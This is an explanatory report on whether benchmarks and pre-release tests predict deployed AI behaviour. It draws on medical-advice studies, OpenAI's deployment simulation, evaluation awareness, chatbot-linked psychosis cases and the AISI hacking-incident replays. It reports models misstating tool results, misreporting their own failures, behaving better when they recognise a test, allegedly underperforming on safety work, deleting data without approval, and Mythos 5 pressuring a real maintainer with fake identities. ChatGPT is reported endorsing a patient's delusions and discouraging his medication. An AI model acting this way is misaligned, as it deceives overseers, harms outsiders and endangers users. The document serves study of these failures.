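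### Dividing up the 61 points

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, used the Oxford data to estimate what caused the drop in the models' scores. They started with the models' score on the doctors' full descriptions, then made the test more like real use one step at a time.

| What the model receives | Whose answer counts | Relevant condition named | Drop in points |
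|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' full description, one message | Model's | 95% | |
| Participants' own words, one message | Model's | 83% | 12 |
| Participants' own words, several turns | Model's | 64% | 19 |
| Participants' own words, several turns | Participant's | 34% | 30 |

The drop from 83% to 64% may be explained by people steering the model towards a wrong answer, even though a longer conversation also lets them add symptoms. Several Oxford participants mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be.

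Raman and colleagues call the first two steps task assumptions. These concern whether the conversations in a test resemble those in use, so researchers can check them against a sample of real conversations. If the test conversations don't resemble the real ones, the test's creators can improve it, for instance by using questions that patients wrote.

The last step depends on an outcome assumption about what happens beyond the conversation. The benchmark treated the model's answer as the final decision, but in use a person decides. A better set of questions can't fix this, because finding out what people do with advice requires data on people. Surrogate outcomes can't fix it either. In a study by Abaluck and colleagues, cited by Raman and colleagues, health workers thought notes were better when written with a model's help, but the model didn't make them better at testing the patients who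 needed tests.

By this count, task assumptions account for 31 points and outcome assumptions for 30. But the steps interact, so each one's share depends on their order. Suppose the researchers had introduced several turns of conversation first, while the model still had the doctors' full description. A model given every symptom at the start may lose little in a longer conversation, so imagine that its score fell only from 95% to 90%. Switching to participants' own words would then lower it from 90% to the same 64%. The longer conversation would account for 5 points instead of 19, and the participants' wording for 26 instead of 12.

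These two steps total 31 points in either order because the start and end points are the same, provided both come before the step in which people decide. If participants had first made decisions using answers based on the doctors' full descriptions, the split between task and outcome assumptions could also have been different. Including or omitting each of the three changes gives eight combinations, and the calculation uses four of them.

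The split also depends on how researchers count. The Oxford team's own figures for how often the models mentioned a relevant condition average 69%. Using that instead of 64% would attribute 26 points to task assumptions and 35 to outcome assumptions. The last share is whatever remains after the other two, so it includes any other difference between models' and people's answers, such as the length of their lists. "About half" is a reasonable summary for this experiment, but Raman and colleagues don't expect the numbers to apply to other experiments.

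They propose a form called a BenchmarkCard. A benchmark's creators fill it in once, stating who wrote the examples, whether each contains all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or several, whether its output counts as the final decision, and what the score measures. Someone considering a deployment then marks which of these assumptions hold in their own setting. For a chatbot that advises patients, the Oxford scenarios' assumption of complete information holds only partially, and the assumption that the model makes the final decision doesn't hold at all.

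The card is meant to guide a sequence of tests. Developers would first check the task assumptions on a small sample of real conversations and fix what fails. They would then look for existing evidence on the outcome assumptions and run behavioural studies or randomised trials on the important ones that remain uncertain. This would save money where existing evidence already supports an assumption. Raman and colleagues haven't yet tested whether the cards improve decisions.

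### When the model works alone

A gap between benchmark scores and results in use can also appear when a model works without a user. In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model received about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt at each task without human help.

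In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores, at 65% each. Their work met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would still have rejected or sent back their work on every task, so the score isn't the share of tasks it could hand over to them. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

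Epoch published another round in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

Models with similar total scores on an index can also have different strengths. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee's analysis of the earlier versions, gives GPT-6 Astra a higher overall score than Fable 5.1 (166 to 164) but a lower score for software engineering (164 to 167). An employer who mainly needs one skill should expect results that differ from the overall ranking.

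*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on professional work. It used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. Both this test and Epoch's are benchmarks. They are closer to real work than an exam is, but their tasks still have to resemble the buyer's work for the scores to predict results in use.

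### Where scores seem to predict better

Raman and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks represent actual use well, because developers can reproduce the working environment in a test. A program that runs correctly in a realistic copy of a company's software should usually run correctly in the original. They offer no data for this, and the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified show that scoring can go wrong even in programming. The argument also applies best to a model working alone. Once a programmer has to describe the problem and decide which suggestions to accept, predicting results from the score again requires the outcome assumptions.

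Tests of software engineering agree to some extent. Lee found GPT-6 Astra behind Fable 5.1 on benchmarks in that field. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, was weak at software engineering on their work-based tasks, although it ranked first overall. These findings modestly support using a score from the relevant field instead of an overall index, but they cover different versions of the model, and neither test measured what happened in a company.

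Epoch's experience with charts is closer to evidence from use. Its staff removed a basic chart-making task from their test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. The task was narrow, and the people who judged the charts also needed them and could see at once whether a chart was good enough to use.

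## Can tests before release predict how a model behaves afterwards?

Tests before release can predict roughly how often a chatbot will misbehave in ordinary conversations, as long as the test conversations resemble real ones and the misbehaviour isn't very rare. Most of the evidence comes from one developer, OpenAI, and some of the predictions were far off.

A claim about how often a model misbehaves needs realistic inputs, because the rate depends on what people ask as well as on the model. If a share wᵢ of all conversations is of type i, and the model misbehaves in a fraction rᵢ of those, the overall rate is the sum of wᵢ × rᵢ over all types. A test made of difficult cases may measure some of the rᵢ well, but it gets the shares wᵢ wrong. For example, OpenAI's Challenging Prompts are real prompts the company selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. GPT-5.4 gave an unacceptable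 response to 21% of the prompts about harassment. In real ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI's graders found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 responses, about 1/330 of the test figure.

### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that keeps the real mix of conversations. They work at OpenAI and call the method deployment simulation. It has six steps:

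1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next response.
3. Run an automated audit of these responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any important new kinds to the list, then freeze the instructions for the graders, which are themselves language models.
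5. Count how often each behaviour appears. This rate is the forecast.
6. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

In the Oxford experiment on medical advice, a language model was a poor stand-in for patients. Deployment simulation avoids that problem because real people wrote all the user messages. But those people can't react to the new model's answer, so the simulation covers only one response per conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues simulated more turns and found no meaningful improvement.

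The study applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, OpenAI's programming tool and conversations with attached files. The forecasts also predict the graders' verdicts, so if the graders missed half of all lies both before and after release, a forecast could look perfect while understating the true rate by half.

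### How accurate were the forecasts?

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. For the kinds of disallowed content that both the simulation and the Challenging Prompts cover, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction right for 12 of these and the Challenging Prompts for 7. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test could not show a change. Without those three changes, the simulation would be right for 9 of 10 and the prompts for 7 of 10. Nine of the 13 changes come from earlier launches, which the team analysed in retrospect.

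Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast rates with the actual ones. Across 60 combinations of behaviour and model, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which stops the most common behaviours from dominating the result. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. An error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000 if the true rate were 10.

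The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others, and any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate well with the outcome. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would stay the same.

Before they looked at the outcomes, the team had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this no-change assumption. The results didn't support it. They scored each forecast by

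−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate and K the number of cases that the graders found in N real responses. The score is higher, and so worse, when the forecast makes the real count more surprising. The simulation scored better than the no-change assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). In other words, if neither method were better, a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 66% of the time.

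| Behaviour (rates per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2's rate, the no-change forecast | Simulation's forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Stating as true what its reasoning indicates is false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

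The simulation's best result was its almost exact forecast of the large rise in misstated tool results. Its poor forecast for fabricated facts roughly cancelled this out, and most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would become much rarer, but it became about three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

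Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed a lot. It beat the no-change assumption on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates moved by a factor of 1.5 or more, and on only 3 of the other 9. Developers most need to know about those 11, but that comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for each of them. Developers also cannot know before release which behaviours will change that much.

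To find the source of the errors, the team had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. The model and the mix of conversations were the same, so any difference from GPT-5.4's actual rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was a difference between its software and ChatGPT's, which it has since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can correct software more easily than they can predict how users will change.

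### What "outcome-blinded" means

Williams and colleagues call their GPT-5.4 forecasts "outcome-blinded", which is a weaker claim than calling them pre-release forecasts. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. After release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until 21 April. The update changed the forecasts but not the list of behaviours, the hypotheses or the scoring.

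After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One had weakened the forecasts based on the Challenging Prompts. The other had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Correcting both mistakes made the simulation look less good. The team reports all three stages.

| Forecasts | Simulation better than assuming no change | Simulation better than Challenging Prompts |
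|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 behaviours (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The p-values are for the average score, not the number of behaviours. The last corrections came after the team had seen the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues don't treat the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation. Only the March forecasts could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and they didn't clearly beat either alternative.

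OpenAI couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because the simulation software had changed too much in the meantime, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model. For example, OpenAI had forecast about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5, then forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When it simulated both models with the new software, it found no significant difference in harassment between them, so the apparent improvement must come mostly from changes in measurement.

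### When a model can tell that it's being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. If this leads the model to behave better during tests, forecasts based on those tests will be too optimistic.

Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of the same model and asked it whether each came from real use or a test. It classed 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, depending on the test, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Conventional tests were often identifiable from their format alone, such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

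Asking a second copy of GPT-5.2 whether a transcript is a test measures what the model can detect when prompted, which may differ from what it notices while working. The team therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for references to grading or oversight. On AIME, a mathematics exam, the second copy recognised 99.9% of transcripts as tests, but only 1.5% contained any such references. In tests designed to provoke scheming, meaning covert pursuit of aims that the developer didn't intend, they appeared in 62% of transcripts, against 0.12% of real conversations. The evidence for the simulation is also incomplete, because the simulated conversations compared here were GPT-5.2 continuing its own earlier conversations. In a forecast, the earlier answers come from an older model, and a new model might notice the difference in style.

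Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by blinding. Patients who know they got a drug may report feeling better for that reason alone, so in a blinded trial they aren't told whether they got the drug or an inactive placebo. The randomised trial of AI scribes wasn't blinded, since the doctors knew whether they had one. Blinding can also fail, for example when a side effect lets patients guess that they are taking the drug.

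A model that recognises a safety test can distort the result more than a patient who guesses their treatment in a clinical trial. The patient already knows they are in a trial, and guessing their group may affect how they rate their pain but has little influence on whether a tumour shrinks. A safety test measures the model's own behaviour, so recognising the test can change the entire result. Being in a trial also affects patients, but it affects both groups, so much of the effect cancels out when researchers compare them. A claim about how often a model behaves in a certain way concerns a single rate, so there is no second group to cancel the effect of being tested.

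Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction r of ordinary cases, recognises a fraction a of tests as tests, and never misbehaves when it recognises one. Testing will then measure a misbehaviour rate of r × (1 − a). If r is 1% and a is 99%, the measured rate is 0.01%, a hundredth of the true rate, and running more test cases makes that figure more precise but no more accurate. Comparisons between models can also be misleading. A model with a true rate of 2% that recognises 80% of tests would score 0.4%, and so look safer than a model with a true rate of 1% that recognises half of them and scores 0.5%.

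Realistic tests are hardest to build for models that use tools. A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and other systems, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' responses. A judge that couldn't tell simulated runs from real ones would pick the simulated run as the real one 50% of the time. At first, the judge did so only 11.6% of the time. The figure rose to 49.5% after they gave the simulator a copy of the code from the time of the original task, records of past tool responses and other help.

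OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a later simulation of this kind, using 54,218 programming tasks from OpenAI staff. The graders flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model voiced this awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer flags than Sol. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although awareness that the models didn't voice still might.

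A targeted test suggested a much larger improvement than the simulation, in which serious flags fell only by about half. OpenAI planted a forbidden shortcut in some very difficult hacking exercises. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested a near-final version of Astra and found voiced awareness in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning effort. Given this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour it saw aren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Some researchers also suspect the model deliberately does badly at certain work. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes Marcus Williams, first author on the simulation paper, as "very worried" that Astra is doing this on safety-related tasks.

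### Failures too rare to see

Even a perfectly realistic simulation will usually miss a failure that is rare enough. If a failure has probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For large n, it is

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

After a million conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million. At that rate, a product that handled 100 million conversations would produce about 300 failures.

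A simulation of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. A 95% chance would require simulating about 30 million conversations. OpenAI says its own experiments are limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages, and it still relies on red teaming and other targeted tests for rarer dangers.

The 3/n rule assumes that the graders catch every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Williams and colleagues made some allowance for missed failures when they predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment in more than 2.9 per 100,000 conversations. They assumed that their audit would find anything that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and they allowed for several new kinds at once. The 3/n rule would have given a threshold of 0.4 per 100,000. The audit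 found no new kind of misalignment.

There is little evidence on how much such an audit would miss. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the audit found it when the team later simulated that model's release. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Developers can look for rarer failures by oversampling the conversations in which they seem most likely, then correcting the estimated rate for the oversampling. This can't reveal failures that arise only in situations missing from the old conversations, such as those a new tool creates. Developers have to look for these failures by running targeted tests before release and monitoring live traffic afterwards.

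### What outside auditors can do

Deployment simulation works best with recent private conversations, which only the developer has. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on the main study, tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared by people who agreed to do so in return for free access to ChatGPT models. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final responses for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with OpenAI's private figures.

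The forecasts were useful but rough. In the main study, which used three of the models, WildChat forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors varied widely, with 95% of forecasts falling within a factor of about 11 of the true rate in Sheahan and Carroll's analysis.

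Forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, as for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short chats, and in 3% of the sample the user only said hello. Outside auditors also usually can't see a model's full reasoning. Hiding it from the graders made forecasts only slightly worse on average, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a doubtful answer as certain.

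Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri, which uses invented scenarios to look for serious misbehaviour, had also tested 11 of these models, and the two rankings of those 11 almost matched (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll don't know which of two explanations is right. Ordinary chats may reveal something about serious risks, or Petri's overall scores may depend heavily on everyday faults such as hallucination, in which case the agreement would be only weak evidence about serious risks.

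An auditor can't use these tests to determine how accurate WildChat forecasts would be for another company's models. WildChat consists of ChatGPT conversations, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than others, and only the other company has the usage data needed to find out. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to check public datasets against their private data, which they could do without releasing any conversations. An auditor making a forecast before release would also need access to the unreleased model.

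## What can a single incident, pilot or site study show?

A single case can show that something is possible, which disproves any claim that it never happens. It may also reveal how it happens and give people reason to look for more cases. It can't show how often it happens. The aspirin instruction that the Davis scribe made up proved that scribes can invent treatment, but not whether they do so in one note in twenty or one in a million.

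A single event gives only a rough estimate of an error rate, even when the number of cases checked is known. If a hospital checks 10,000 notes and finds one dangerous error, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1 in 395,000 to 1 in 1,800, a 220-fold range.

Pilots and site studies often include many people, so they can give a rate for one place, but that place is still a single case. A hospital can't learn how much results differ between hospitals by studying only its own patients, no matter how many it includes.

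### Judging cause in one patient

Suppose a patient starts a new drug and gets a rash. Doctors can't see what would have happened without the drug, so they check whether the rash appeared a plausible time after the first dose, whether it faded when the patient stopped taking the drug (dechallenge), whether it came back when the patient took the drug again (rechallenge), and whether something else, such as an infection, could explain it. A rash that comes back on rechallenge is often the most convincing evidence, because a coincidence is unlikely to happen twice, but doctors avoid giving the drug again if the first reaction was dangerous.

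A scale that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981 scores how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction. A reaction gets 2 points if it followed the drug, 1 if it improved after the patient stopped taking the drug, and 2 if it returned when the drug was given again. It gains 2 points if nothing else is likely to have caused it and loses 1 if something else could have. Six more questions cover matters such as dose and objective evidence. The drug is rated a definite cause at 9 points or more, a probable one at 5 to 8, a possible one at 1 to 4, and a doubtful one at 0 or less.

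This reasoning works well for a rash in someone who is otherwise stable, but badly for events that happen only once, such as a fatal heart attack, and for illnesses that come and go on their own.

### Chatbots and psychosis

Psychosis, a loss of touch with reality that may involve delusions or hallucinations, often comes and goes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history whose partner and friend brought him to an emergency department. About a week earlier, he had taken a large amount of psilocybin, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He had since slept about five hours in six nights. He was also having long conversations with ChatGPT-4o and believed his brain had been rewired and perfected.

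The man gave his doctors a transcript of his conversation with ChatGPT. Few published cases include such a transcript. ChatGPT told him he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness", suggested ways to promote his revelations and discouraged him from taking olanzapine, his prescribed antipsychotic. It also gave some sensible advice, such as to get enough sleep and not to leave his job without a plan.

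The transcript can't show that ChatGPT caused the episode. The conversation began after he took the drugs, which can cause such episodes on their own. His doctors restricted his use of chatbots and he recovered over several weeks, but he also got olanzapine, sleeping pills and therapy, and he stopped taking psychedelics. Nobody would expose him to the chatbot again to see whether the episode recurred. Even scored generously on Naranjo's scale (2 points for timing, 1 for recovery and 1 for objective evidence, minus 1 for the other likely cause), the case gets 3 points, which makes the chatbot only a possible cause. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause.

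The case is much better evidence for narrower claims. It shows that this version of ChatGPT could endorse grandiose beliefs and argue against a patient's treatment. It also suggests that the advice affected his care, because he initially declined olanzapine and said the chatbot had influenced him. But he refused the drug again weeks later, after the restriction on chatbots began, so he may have had other reasons too.

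In other cases, the order of events is different. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot in the three months before she reached hospital. Its replies suggested she had supernatural powers. This timing fits a chatbot effect better, but she also had a fever, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia, which point to a possible physical illness. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who began spending most evenings with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed his psychosis. Heavy chatbot use can't have started his illness, though it could have made treatment harder.

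Calling all these cases "AI psychosis" hides such differences. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, distinguishes several possible roles for a chatbot, which might trigger new symptoms, amplify existing ones, help a delusion develop or be its subject.

Larger studies have since searched hospital records for cases. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* covers 215,712 patients who received mental health care. Software and then people screened the records, and raters classified 28 patients as having AI psychosis. Another 28 had psychotic content related to AI, and 17 had neutral interactions with it. The 28 cases of AI psychosis make up 0.013% of the patients, or about 1 in 7,700. This figure can't give the risk of using a chatbot, because nobody knows how many of the patients used one, and it leaves out cases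 that no clinician recorded.

A Danish study had similar limits. A team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard screened the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness and, according to Aarhus University's *New research*, found several cases in which chatbot use seemed to have done harm, mostly by worsening delusions. Futurism reports that the records contained 181 notes that mentioned chatbots. Such notes became more common over time, but NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* reports that Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff. He also thinks that many cases go undetected. Clinicians may be more likely to note chatbot use when it looks harmful, which would make the notes a poor guide to how often it is harmless.

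Coincidence alone would produce many such cases. Shah and Morrin cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users, or 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania, which implies about 800 million users. In 2019, Jongsma and colleagues pooled studies from many countries and estimated that about 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. If OpenAI's users had this average risk, more than 200,000 of them would become psychotic for the first time each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have transcripts full of delusions. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of chatbots, concludes that the evidence so far can suggest mechanisms but can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

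### Replaying an incident

Rechallenge is much easier with an AI model than with a patient, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) showed after a test went wrong in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise on a simulated network, run 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 runs, a model acted against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious run, it tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code.

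A single run in which a model deceives outsiders without instruction is enough to disprove the claim that it does so only when told to, but not enough to estimate a rate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%), but the runs weren't independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the exercise look impossible to solve within its limits.

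Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so it may have mistaken them for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation at AISI. They took a summary of the model's work from just before it submitted the harmful code and added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. The model then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while software without internet access simulated the results of its actions.

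Given about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. Given all 16, it still continued in all 25 replays, so a lack of information about the maintainer can't have been the whole cause.

Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 replays, down from 25, when the 16 clarifications came with a section telling it outright not to attack. Järviniemi and colleagues stress the three failures, which are worrying, but the drop is also strong evidence that an explicit ban prevents most of this conduct. AISI's original test included no such specific instruction. The true failure rate under a ban is uncertain, since 3 out of 25 gives a 95% interval of about 3% to 31%.

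Replays have an advantage over rechallenge in medicine, where a patient's first reaction may change how they respond to the second dose. Every replay starts from the same point, and researchers can run hundreds. But the surroundings are simulated and a model may detect this, which is why Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays.

They also looked for a mechanism by asking Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. It often gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was not. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such tools. All the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that would let it carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, but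 they had no access to the training process and call their evidence for this indirect.

To test whether the conduct was specific to one exercise, the team ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% or less. The conduct therefore occurs outside the original exercise and in more than one developer's models. But these percentages apply to scenarios built to provoke it, and each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at the task.

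Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also more often raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. The comparison therefore can't show whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising tests.

Anthropic's count of four other incidents shows how much a rate can depend on its denominator. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first found three of them among about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet, or 1 in 47,000. It later scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found four in total, or 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search added a huge number of transcripts in which such an incident was much less likely.

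### Eight months in one company

A case can also be a whole workplace. Ranganathan and Ye (2026) studied a US technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. They observed staff in person two days a week, followed internal communication channels and held more than 40 in-depth interviews with people in engineering, product, design, research and operations. The company paid for AI tools but didn't require anyone to use them. Schwartz and Waters use this field study to illustrate their layers of evidence.

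In *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, Ranganathan and Ye report three changes. People took on tasks that had belonged to others; designers, for example, began writing code. They let work spill into breaks and evenings, because sending a quick prompt hardly felt like work. They also kept more tasks going at once. Several said they felt more productive but no less busy.

These observations disprove the claim that AI tools always leave workers with more free time. They also show how the tools can add work, which a survey of hours could miss. When designers and product managers wrote code with AI, engineers had to review and correct it, often in response to informal requests. A study of only the designers and product managers would have counted their extra output but not the engineers' extra work.

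The title is broader than a study of one company can support. There was no comparison group, so a tight deadline or a change in the business could have made people busier over the same months. Staff chose whether to use the tools, and people who enjoy trying new software may also be the most willing to take on extra tasks. The result could differ in a hospital or a call centre, where managers set the workload. The research is still in progress. An employer could use it to decide what to measure, starting with the time experienced staff spend fixing colleagues' AI-assisted work.

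### The Epic sepsis model

Site studies can provide stronger evidence when they test a specific claim. Hundreds of hospitals used a model sold by Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

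In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an external validation of a sepsis prediction model, testing it on patients whose data had not been used to develop it. Across 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, the model had an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, it missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%), yet it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Doctors would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

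This showed that a hospital couldn't install the model and assume it would perform as Epic reported. The study couldn't show how the model performed elsewhere, and Epic objected that it ignored the tuning hospitals should do before using the model. Part of the gap also came from scoring whole hospital stays. When Wong and colleagues scored individual predictions for the next 4 to 24 hours, the AUC was 0.72 to 0.76.

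In 2023, Lyons and colleagues reported AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in one US network, so Michigan's poor result wasn't unique, and the model's accuracy varied a lot between hospitals. Epic had already overhauled the model by then. STAT, a health news outlet, reported in 2022 that Epic was advising hospitals to train the new version on their own patients' data. Epic also made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, which are a poor basis for an early warning because a doctor who has ordered antibiotics may already suspect an infection.

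### How cases come to light

The cases people hear about are rarely a random sample. Early accounts of chatbots and psychosis came largely from the press. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025), for example, draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report about a 56-year-old man with a history of alcohol problems and a suicide attempt. Journalists look for dramatic stories, and psychiatric hospitals see people who are already very ill, so both sources overrepresent severe outcomes and miss people who had an odd conversation with a chatbot but came to no harm.

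Companies that sell AI have an incentive to publicize their best results. Suppose 100 hospitals try an AI scribe that has no effect on how long doctors spend on notes. That time still changes for unrelated reasons, with an average change of zero and a standard deviation of 10%. In the five hospitals with the best results, it would fall by about 20% on average. The vendor could publish accurate case studies of those five hospitals and still badly mislead buyers. To interpret a success story, a buyer needs to know how many customers tried the product and how the vendor chose which ones to write about.

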